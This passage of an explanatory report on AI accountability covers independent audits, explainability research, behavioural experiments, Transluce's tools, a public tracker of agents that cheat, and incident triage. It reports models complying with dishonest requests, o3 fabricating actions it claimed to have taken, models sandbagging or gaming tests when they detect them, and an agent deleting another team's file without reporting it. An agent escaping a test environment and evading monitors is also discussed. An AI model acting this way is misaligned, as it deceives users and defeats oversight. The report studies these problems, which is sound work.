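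The pilot fell short of the design in three ways. Rewriting the model to run only on publicly available code would have taken too much work, so some of Google's code stayed hidden, and nobody could inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches the published version, because the process uses private keys. Finally, Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker conspire against them, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test.

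Trask and colleagues report all of these limitations, although half of the 30 authors work for Google. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) are less careful in the company's announcement for general readers, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. They state flatly that Google cannot see the evaluator's questions, and leave the qualifications to the technical report.

According to MINT Research, AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its test, then gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a score, so the public knows that an independent body tested the model on questions Google had probably never seen, but not how well the model did. This was a trial of the method, so not publishing a score is understandable. But a company could use the same arrangement to advertise that its model had been independently tested while hiding a bad result. An audit can hold a company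 to account only if an agreement or a law determines in advance who receives the result. Illinois will do this from 2028, when large developers must publish summaries of their audits.

Trask and colleagues cite a figure of less than 5% extra computing for the encryption, and say that legal agreements and code review took most of the effort. However, the pilot used a single graphics chip, and the largest models need many linked machines.

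### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor that depends on a company's money has a reason to judge it leniently. AVERI took no payment for the Gemini test, and its policy is to refuse cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. It accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which has some value but is hard for an auditor of those models to avoid. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names the charitable funder Coefficient Giving as the long-term supporter of the software that managed the enclave, and Google, Microsoft and Meta among its early backers.

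Charitable donations are unlikely to cover regular audits of every large developer. Brundage has suggested that companies contribute to a common fund, or that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditor. The second idea addresses the more serious problem, the auditor's dependence on the company it audits, because an auditor that gets its work from a regulator has less to lose by reporting bad results. New York's hiring law, by contrast, lets an employer choose and pay the firm that audits its software, and hire a different one the following year if it dislikes the result.

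## Who studies and explains how machines behave?

Auditors rely on methods developed by researchers in universities, public institutes, non-profits and AI companies. Alice depends on these researchers even more, since she can't examine the bank's model herself. They ask different questions about the same machine. A computer scientist might want to know which facts about Alice produced her score, while a linguist might ask what she would need to hear to understand it. A behavioural scientist might give the model thousands of invented applications and count the refusals. How far each of them gets depends a good deal on how much of the model they can see, and also on who pays them.

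### University laboratories

Many computer science departments now have a group that develops methods for explaining how machines behave. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Explainable Machine Learning Group Homepage* describes one in Germany that began in January 2024. The group works on both approaches in the debate that Rudin began: explaining black-box models and building neural networks that people can understand from the start.

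In June 2024, the Max Planck group's first doctoral student arrived, and OpenAI gave the group a grant of credits for using its models through its programming interface. Researchers could use the credits to test a method that needs only inputs and outputs, such as LIME, but not to trace a circuit, because the credits don't give access to a model's parameters. The grant is too small to be much evidence about the group's independence, though free access to one company's models may well influence which models people study.

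University researchers have full access to models they train themselves and to models whose parameters anyone can download. They can check an explanation against the model's actual computation, which is how they found that SHAP can assign zero importance to an input that determines the answer. But these are often not the models people use. Du and colleagues, for instance, used models with at most 8 billion parameters to test which reasoning steps matter.

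### Explanation as a conversation

Other researchers focus on the person receiving the explanation. TRR 318 "Constructing Explainability" is a research centre shared by the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld. Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2* repeats a common criticism of the field, that developers' requirements drive it more than users' do. It proposes that the person explaining and the person listening should build the explanation together, which the centre calls co-construction.

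Suppose Alice learns from the bank's software that her debts were too high. She asks how that can be, since she has only one loan. Her question suggests she doesn't know that her unused credit card limits count as debt, so the software explains that first. A fixed letter would have to include every such point for every applicant, or leave her to guess.

In the first four-and-a-half-year phase, the researchers studied how people explain things to each other and to machines, and built early systems that adapt during a conversation. They found that people need different kinds of explanation, and that these needs change as the explanation proceeds. TRR 318 goes further, stating that explanations work only if they take account of the listener's perspective. That claim is too strong, because Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment found a large benefit from written explanations that apparently were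 not tailored to anyone. But differences between listeners could help to explain why the effect of explanations varies so much between experiments.

The second phase covers the context of an explanation, such as the setting and what the two sides already know. In one new project, researchers use conversation analysis, the close study of how people take turns and respond to each other, to follow users as they question systems like ChatGPT. In another, researchers are trying to adapt language models to detect what a listener has understood and where she is still unsure.

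The risk is that a system tracking Alice's beliefs could also work out which explanation would satisfy her, whether or not it is true. Language models already give false reasons when people ask them to explain their answers, as Hao and colleagues found with the missing Einstein. A conversation about her loan would be safer if the language model chose only the order and wording, and the facts came from calculations on the bank's scoring model.

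### Machines as a subject for behavioural science

People can learn a lot about an animal by watching what it does, without tracing its nerves, and *Machine Behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed studying AI in a similar way. The paper, which has 23 authors, argued that computer science alone can't explain how machines affect society, and called for a research programme that draws on all the sciences. Iyad Rahwan now directs the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Humans and Machines* lists the centre's main papers, on subjects from driverless cars to human culture, and a conference on machine behaviour that the centre held in May 2026.

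In one of those papers, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. They showed 597 Americans ten rolls of a die on a screen and paid them one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program report for them, which they instructed in one of three ways.

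| Who reported the rolls | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program, with a rule from the participant for each roll | about 75% |
| A program, trained on examples that the participant chose | about 50% |
| A program, with a dial that the participant set between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, repeated this but let everyone in the three program groups choose whether to delegate or report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and they behaved almost exactly like the people in the first study. Köbis and colleagues think people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and that the dial lets them ask for extra money without saying how the program should get it.

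The figure for the dial looks slightly worse than it is. The dial had seven settings, and all but the most accurate one counted as at least partial cheating, so someone who turned it at random would have counted as honest one time in seven, close to the actual rate. But random choices would have landed on maximum profit only one time in seven, and between a third and a half of the people who cheated chose that setting. The pattern also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

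This matters for accountability because many real systems work like the dial. Köbis and colleagues mention a ride-sharing algorithm, designed to maximise profit, that urged drivers to move to create an artificial shortage and raise fares. A manager who sets such a goal can truthfully tell a regulator that nobody ordered the software to do anything wrong. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky recommend disclosing the metric a system maximises, which would make that defence harder to use.

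### Who carries out a dishonest request?

In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English, one set for a human assistant and one for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and requests to cheat were not significantly more common for the machine than for the human. But the human and AI assistants differed in how they acted on the instructions. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and offered them a bonus for doing what the writer had intended.

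They then repeated the study with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and had to declare their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary for general readers, gives the share of fully dishonest requests that each kind of assistant carried out.

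| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Other models behaved similarly. On the die rolls, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of the fully dishonest requests, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. The researchers tried adding warnings, either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. A general reminder about fairness did little to stop the newer models. The most effective warning was "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances", placed at the end of the user's message. Such a warning is not much help in practice, because a user who wants to cheat won't add it, and a company would have to write a separate prohibition for every task.

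The public summary is less careful than the paper when it quotes Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, as saying that AI can lead people to request things they might not ask of another person. The evidence for this is weak for written instructions. There was no clear difference on the die rolls, and in the tax game people wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human 85.0%. Her remark is easier to defend for the dial, because nobody can set a dial on a human assistant, but the study didn't compare the dial with a human assistant.

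All four language models are old, and current ones may refuse more often. The study also doesn't show why the models complied. Köbis and colleagues suggest that complying carries no moral burden for a machine, which is reasonable, but counting the models' reports can't establish it. They also couldn't explain why every kind of warning worked on GPT-4 but mostly failed on the newer models. They suspect that developers trained the newer models more heavily to please users. A researcher inside one of the companies could investigate that, but it can't be done just by sending prompts and reading the answers.

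Programs posing as participants have also become a nuisance in research on people. In the tax study, the researchers hid white text on a white background that told the reader to name hazelnut as their favourite ice cream. Humans couldn't see it, so anyone who mentioned hazelnut was probably a program. With this and other checks, the researchers threw out 41 of 993 supposed participants. Rahwan, in *Machine Behavior*, lists a 2026 paper on what it calls the pollution of online behavioural research by language models.

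### Public tools for inspecting models

The Berlin experiments needed only short instructions and ten numbers, but an AI agent's transcript, the record of everything it wrote and did, can be too long for anyone to read in full. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched in October 2024, makes Docent, a program that summarises and searches transcripts and groups similar ones. According to Transluce, more than 25 organisations have used Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR.

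Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) investigated why GPT-5.1 Codex had scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. When Transluce ran the test again, the newer model was 11.4 percentage points behind. Docent compared runs in which one model failed with runs in which the other succeeded at the same task, and in under an hour it pointed to the time limit. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its runs and the older one in 29%, and the test's instructions had never mentioned a limit. On tasks where neither ran out of time, the newer model was ahead by 7 points. This doesn't show that it was better overall, because excluding the tasks with timeouts also excludes much of the slow work, but a customer who saw only the leaderboard would have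 drawn the wrong conclusion about why the newer model scored lower.

In its best-known finding, Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 before the model's release in April 2025 and found that it persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. Users often can't tell from the reply alone whether the model did the work. A complete transcript would show them, which is a good reason for companies to let users see what an agent did as well as what it reports.

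Another Transluce tool, Monitor, displays which neurons are active inside a model with public parameters. A reader of Transluce's founding letter described using it on a Llama model that had said "berry" contains no letter r. The active neurons included some for currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is short for rupees. When the reader suppressed them, the model correctly answered two. In this single anecdote, a member of the public did a simple version of what Anthropic's researchers did with the spider and the ant.

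The founding letter argues that such tools should be open because companies have a commercial interest in finding their own products safe. Another reader objected that companies can game anything public. A company can run an open test as often as it likes and adjust its model until the model passes, whereas an evaluator who runs the test as a service at least knows how many attempts the company made. The objection is sound for tests with fixed questions but much weaker for a program like Docent, which searches for whatever behavior is there.

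Transluce's next plan is more ambitious. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training a model on a large collection of experiments on another model. People could then ask it, for example, whether the other model's chain of thought affects its answer or merely justifies it afterwards. Steinhardt wants the answers to come with evidence that people can justifiably trust. Providing such evidence will probably be the hard part, because the AI agents that METR's reviewers relied on made mistakes.

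### Researchers on the inside

AI companies' own interpretability teams can examine their models most closely. Anthropic's researchers could replace "spider" with "ant" inside Claude because they had access to its parameters and activations. Company teams can also study how a behaviour arises. Google compared a training run that penalised the model's reasoning with one that didn't, which nobody outside the company could have done with a Gemini model.

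But outsiders can check only part of this work. Neel Nanda's replication on another company's public model is good evidence for Anthropic's method, but not for the exact percentages reported for Claude. Anthropic also pays the researchers and decides what they publish. Both Anthropic and Google have published findings that embarrassed them, so their research teams do more than marketing, but nobody outside knows what they have left out.

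Outsiders can challenge the companies' methods when a suitable model is public. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits through features instead of single neurons. In work published in November 2025, however, Transluce argued that researchers can find circuits among ordinary neurons. Nanda cited this work as a reason to support the laboratory in a comment on its fundraising page.

Britain's AI Security Institute sits between the two. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, describes its Model Transparency team, led by Joseph Bloom. The team studies how and why AI systems are becoming harder to oversee, for example because models detect that they are being tested. It tests models from the outside and examines their internals, and has identified public models that game tests of how they tend to behave. The institute's *Blog* describes a December 2025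 study of ten ways to detect sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test.

The Institute has early access to several companies' models and can read the models' reasoning. This lets it compare rival models' reasoning, which Roytburg and colleagues couldn't do because the companies gave them only summaries. The Institute answers to the British government and doesn't sell models, so it is independent of the companies' profits. But it works closely with their safety teams and has hired people from them, so its outlook isn't entirely independent of the companies'.

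### What each kind of access can support

| What researchers can see | Example | What they can establish | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces on the public internet | Transluce's incident investigations | An agent did a particular thing | Often, which model it was and who ran it |
| A model's answers | Köbis and colleagues | How often the model does something in a test | Why it does it |
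| Public parameters | University laboratories | Which internal features change the output | Whether closed models work the same way |
| Unreleased models and their reasoning | AI Security Institute | How rival models compare before release | Much of how training produced the behaviour |
| Parameters, training data and records | Company teams | How a behaviour arose | Independent confirmation |

Investigators with the least access can still find things that nobody has disclosed. Transluce's *Research* lists several investigations from the autumn of 2026 that used traces agents had left on a public website, urlquery. In one, an agent had apparently been working on a question from a well-known AI test, and had spread its code over 42 web addresses. The investigators couldn't identify the model or its operator, so they couldn't ask anyone for an explanation.

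Testing a model's answers may not show how it behaves for the public, because most researchers use the programming interface while most of the public uses an app, and the two can behave differently. Transluce looked at this in August 2026 with special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but still sometimes struggled with requests such as a role-play about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic also made the simulations more realistic by supplying anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for support, which an outsider working alone would have had to guess.

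More access usually comes with conditions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for its staff to spend six weeks inside OpenAI from early December 2026. They will examine the tests the company uses to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, and they can read the raw reasoning of the models, at least one of which is for internal use only. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. It can also ask for non-public information to be removed from the report, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models.

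The last restriction is the most serious, because it covers the models that outsiders know least about. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, but it belongs to the organisation under review. Transluce will at least publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so that readers can judge how much weight to give the report. In September more than 200 researchers and others signed a letter asking all the leading companies to admit independent evaluators, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

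### How much money, and whose?

There appears to be no good total for the size or funding of this field, which overlaps with computer science, psychology and AI safety, and company teams' budgets are mostly not public. Figures for single organisations give a rough idea of scale. Bielefeld University's *Renewal of TRR 318* (2025) reports that the German Research Foundation, a public funder, approved about €14 million for the centre's second phase, three and a half years from January 2026. That is about €4 million a year for more than 60 researchers from seven disciplines. Transluce, a laboratory, set out to raise $11 million for one year, partly to expand its computing budget tenfold. The AI Security Institute calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team for understanding the risks of advanced AI, and most of its job offers to researchers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year.

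Public funding makes the German centres the most clearly independent of developers, but they have no special access to the leading models. Transluce has more access, but its funding is less clearly separate from developers. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and, as of November 2026, had done no paid evaluations. Its staff may not evaluate a company in which they or their spouses have a significant financial interest.

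These are sensible rules, and few organisations publish so much about their donors. Still, more than a third of the money came from people whose employers Transluce evaluates, and a harsh report on Anthropic could discourage some of Transluce's most generous supporters from giving again. A harsh report on OpenAI might please them, which is presumably why the policy also requires Transluce to disclose money from a company's immediate competitors and their employees. The policy counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so someone who left Anthropic with a large shareholding and donated a month later would not appear in the 32%.

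## How does transparency guide where attention and money go?

Nobody has enough trained people to examine every AI system closely. A regulator has only so many inspectors, a newsroom can afford only a few long investigations a year, and a fund that pays for one study has to turn down others. Most readers will spend a few minutes at most on a document. Published information can help all of them, even when it explains nothing about how a model works, as long as it leads them to examine or fund something more useful than they would otherwise have chosen.

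A made-up example shows how much this can matter. A regulator supervises 100 lending systems like the one at Alice's bank. Ten are faulty, but the regulator doesn't know which, and its only inspector has time to check ten. On average, the number of faulty systems the inspector finds is

(number of checks) × (share of faulty systems in the group the inspector picks from)

| How the inspector picks | Calculation | Faulty systems found |
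|---|---|---|
| At random from all 100 | 10 × 10/100 | 1 |
| From 20 systems that look risky in the banks' disclosures, 7 of them faulty | 10 × 7/20 | 3.5 |
| From 20 that look risky after banks have learned to hide faults, 1 of them faulty | 10 × 1/20 | 0.5 |

Honest disclosures more than triple the number of faulty systems the inspector finds. When banks hide their faults, the inspector finds fewer by following the disclosures than by choosing systems at random, and would find more by checking only the systems that look safe, since 9 of those 80 are faulty. Disclosures help only if faults are more common among the systems they flag than among all systems, which here means at least 3 of the 20 flagged systems must be faulty.

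The inspector can't tell from the disclosures whether this is so, but could find out by using two of the ten checks on randomly chosen systems that look safe. When disclosures are honest, this lowers the average from 3.5 to about 2.9, but the regulator would eventually notice if the safe-looking systems were faulty more often than the risky-looking ones. With two such checks a year, that could take a very long time, so the method suits a regulator with hundreds of inspections better than one with ten. The same arithmetic applies when a city ranks welfare applications for investigation, except that a wasted check there means a person is investigated needlessly.

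### Letter grades in restaurant windows

Governments have long used disclosure to change what people buy and what companies sell. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) calls this targeted transparency and studies eighteen examples, including corporate financial reports, nutrition labels and school report cards. It defines the term as a government requiring organisations to disclose "standardized, comparable, and disaggregated information" about specific products or practices for a specific public purpose, a definition quoted in Brookings' *The efficacy of information policy*. Disaggregated means that each product or organisation has its own figures rather than being averaged with others. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung) explains that governments turn to this approach when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical, and gives calorie counts on American menus as an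 example.

Transparency policies work only if people see the information when they are choosing, understand it and choose differently because of it. The organisation then has to notice that it is losing customers and decide that improving costs less than losing them. Both sides have to do this routinely. The policies are still popular, and The American Prospect's *Sunlight solution* reports that three researchers counted 133 that the US federal government adopted between 1996 and 2005. But the researchers found that such policies are frequently ineffective or even counterproductive, often because the information is incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it is for.

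Most AI disclosure doesn't meet their definition. Each developer chooses the tests in its own system card, so a customer can't easily compare two models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is standardised, but it doesn't measure how safe the models are.

The standard success story is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display a grade card in the window. Inspectors had been visiting for years, so the main change was that customers could see the results. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores, restaurants' tax records and hospital admissions before and after the cards were introduced. The cards raised scores by about 5%. Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with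 a B, whereas hygiene scores had not affected revenue before the cards. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

The fall in illness was crucial to the argument because it showed that the kitchens were cleaner. Higher scores alone might have meant that inspectors had become more generous.

This finding has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, went back to the hospital data and added more than twenty years to the original five. The basic calculation was

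effect of grades = (change in Los Angeles) − (change in the rest of California)

which is right only if illness would have changed equally in both places without the grades. But Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history a few years earlier, and cases there were falling back to normal. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not introduced grades, they found nearly the same "effect".

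Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness in Los Angeles did fall compared with central and northern California, though not significantly compared with the rest of the south. They suggest that the grades may have led restaurants in neighbouring counties to clean up too. This is possible, but admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994, well before the grades, and the outbreak explains the pattern more simply. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But without the fall in illness, it is much harder to tell whether the scores reflected cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors.

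The 20% figure had meanwhile influenced how governments spent a good deal of public money. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grading after the 2003 paper, and in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues found, officials or commentators cited the fall in illness. New York City set aside $3.2 million for its scheme, which increased its food safety budget by about 19%. Ho and colleagues had also believed the figure, and discovered the problem while planning a trial of grades in the Seattle area.

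Grades can also divert attention from the problems they are meant to reveal. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) found that New York's restaurant grades shifted inspectors away from more serious health hazards and towards settling disputes about grades. A good score there did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later. In San Diego, the study's other main city, nearly every restaurant got an A, so grades barely helped diners choose. The study covered more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, according to the abstract in NYU Privacy Research Group's *Comment on "Fudging the Nudge"* (2013).

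### What happened to the companies an audit named

The clearest evidence from AI is the face recognition audit that Bommasani and colleagues describe. Gender Shades, published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It compared error rates for men and women with lighter and darker skin, and found that the programs were much less accurate for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, about seven weeks before the companies' names became public.

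Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each program's highest and lowest error rates among the groups tested.

| Company | In the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
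| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. They probably would not all have improved this much so quickly without the audit, but nobody measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. In the repeat test, Raji and Buolamwini also found that IBM's program had an error rate of 17% for darker-skinned women. IBM had reported 3.5% on its own version of the test, but it had counted only the cases in which its program was at least 99% confident.

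A later study suggests that companies fixed what the audit measured and little else. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested programs from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. Earlier audits had named Microsoft and Amazon, but not Clarifai. When the programs guessed gender, Microsoft's gap was 0.25 points, Amazon's was 0.5 and Clarifai's was 19.1. When they guessed age, which the earlier audits had not covered, Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of about 29 points, and Clarifai's was 11.

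Age is harder to guess than gender, and there are no earlier figures for it, so the two companies may have made progress on age that the study couldn't detect. The study also questions whether gender was the best thing to improve, since a program that sorts everyone into male and female can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it is accurate by its own standard.

Civil rights groups and a United States senator cited the audit in letters to companies and federal agencies, and the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* reports more than 3,400 academic citations of it. In 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft paused sales of the technology to police. Those decisions followed the protests over racial justice that June, so the audit was only part of the reason for them.

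### A public table of agents that cheat

On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched something similar for current models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It publishes results from 17 safety tests and has reports on 78 models. One test, which covers 20 models, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

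OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A business that chose its supplier by reputation alone could therefore end up with a model that cheats about eight times as often as another from the same company.

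The tracker has several advantages over system cards. An outside company runs the same test on every model, and the score is a single percentage that a layperson can more or less understand. News reports can still misstate what it measures. Faisal gives Astra's rate as 0.8% of scenarios, which is impossible with 25 scenarios, because cheating in one would be 4%. The figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

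Early coverage has also concentrated on this one test. Faisal's headline is about cheating, and so is Cawley's (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. A hospital might care more about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which Gray Swan measured at 17.0% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A company whose assistant handles customers' messages might care more about whether instructions hidden in a message can hijack the assistant.

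It is far too early to know whether the tracker changes anything. The Gender Shades follow-up suggests how to find out. Researchers could check whether companies with bad scores improve more than comparable companies that Gray Swan hasn't tested, and whether they also improve on kinds of cheating that the tracker leaves out. They would also need to check whether customers switch models. Alice can't switch, because her bank chooses the model, so any pressure on the developer would have to come from the bank or its regulator.

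Gray Swan also uses money to direct attention, and has paid more than $1 million in prizes to people who try to get past models' safeguards in public competitions. It adds the attacks they discover to its tests. The competitions have produced 8.5 million conversations with 147 models since September 2024, far more than a startup's staff could have written.

### Which incident report should someone read first?

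Governments that require companies to report incidents will soon have to decide which reports officials should spend time on. *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer et al., Carnegie Endowment) includes this triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports in which users complain of AI agents misbehaving. A language model rated 121 of them (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and 1,468 (40.7%) as negligible. An official who read 20 reports a day would need about 180 working days for the whole collection, but only about six for the severe ones. Nobody has verified the reports, though, and the official should read a random sample of those rated negligible before relying on the model's ratings.

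Severity alone is also not enough. An agent that escapes from a test environment and happens to break nothing does negligible harm, but the report of its escape may be the most important one that year. A simple scheme would therefore be based on both how bad an incident was and whether anyone had seen one like it before.

| | Familiar kind of incident | New kind of incident |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Act at once, and ask why existing safeguards failed | Act at once, and bring in outside investigators |
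| Little or no harm | Count it, and watch for a trend | Have a specialist read it soon, as a possible early warning |

Existing reporting rules depend more on an incident's severity than on its novelty. Signatories to the European code of practice for general-purpose models must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that.

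*When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, also covers incidents that have not yet hurt anyone. Officials would first check whether AI was a cause. A few kinds of incident would then go straight to the highest level, because it may be too late to intervene once the harm is confirmed. These include help with chemical or biological weapons, theft of a model's parameters and a developer's loss of control over a model. For all other incidents, officials would check whether the report belongs to a wider pattern and then rate the harm on a five-level scale. California's SB 53, by contrast, leaves out theft and loss of control unless somebody is killed or injured.

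Novelty is harder to judge than harm because officials need a record of past incidents for comparison, and because a strange report often has an ordinary explanation. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* lists several such explanations for a model that seems to have done something unprecedented while evading its monitors, including that it may have repeated something from its training data or that the company's logs may be incomplete. The developer is best placed to check these quickly, but it has an interest in finding an ordinary explanation, so the paper recommends that its account not be treated as final.

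The order in which an office should read incident reports also depends on what the reports are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven choices in designing a reporting system, starting with its goal. The others include who reports to whom, whether near misses count, whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report is made. An office that wants to compensate victims can reasonably start with the worst harm, while one that wants to prevent future accidents has more reason to read near misses and probably to protect the people who report them.

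### Too much information, and too little from some companies

More disclosure can leave readers worse informed if they have no time to find the part that matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, an experiment with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, suggests that it helps to choose what to show and where to show it. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores compared with others. Adding an alert that appeared only for the worst restaurants reduced intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one. The city already had all of this information, so the gain came from showing people a small part of it when they were choosing a restaurant.

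The equivalent for AI might be a warning in the online catalogue where a bank's staff choose a model. The warning would help Alice only indirectly, but she would not have to read anything.

Somebody still has to choose what goes into the warning. The Transparency Policy Project, run by Fung, Graham and Weil, suggests that public and private groups could interpret complicated data for consumers, workers and citizens. In *Fudging the nudge*, Ho argues that such groups can also examine how well restaurant inspections work if a city releases its detailed records. His own study did this and found that New York's grades were unreliable, which the letter in a restaurant's window would never have revealed.

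People also tend to focus on what has been measured. Raji and colleagues recommend examining how a company builds and tests its product as well as how it scores. They cite research on tax in Australia and Malaysia, where auditors got firms to pay more of what they owed by examining their internal procedures as well as the documents they submitted. The three face recognition companies also offered programs that recognise celebrities. Clarifai's did well on the test photographs, but 74% of the celebrities it could name were white, which the accuracy score did not reflect. However, examining procedures takes longer than examining scores, so inspectors who do both will get to fewer companies.

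Companies can look better without improving, for example by training a model on the test or preparing for an inspection whose date they know. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop them from entering training data, and Los Angeles inspected restaurants at random times. But outsiders can't check whether private questions are any good. Gray Swan could reduce this problem by publishing old questions once it has replaced them. None of these measures helps much if a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, which can happen without the company intending it.

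Transparency can put the most open companies at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents in a year, but one reports nine and the other reports two. A journalist who counts reports will investigate the first, a cautious bank will buy from the second, and both developers will learn to report less. Counting public complaints puts popular products at a similar disadvantage, because an agent with ten million users will draw more complaints than a worse one with ten thousand.

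Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use would correct for popularity, but few companies publish usage figures. The most promising way to correct for differences in candour is to ask every company the same questions and penalise hidden incidents much more heavily than reported ones. The penalty will deter companies from hiding incidents only if hidden incidents sometimes come to light, so a regulator should also reserve some inspections for companies that report nothing.
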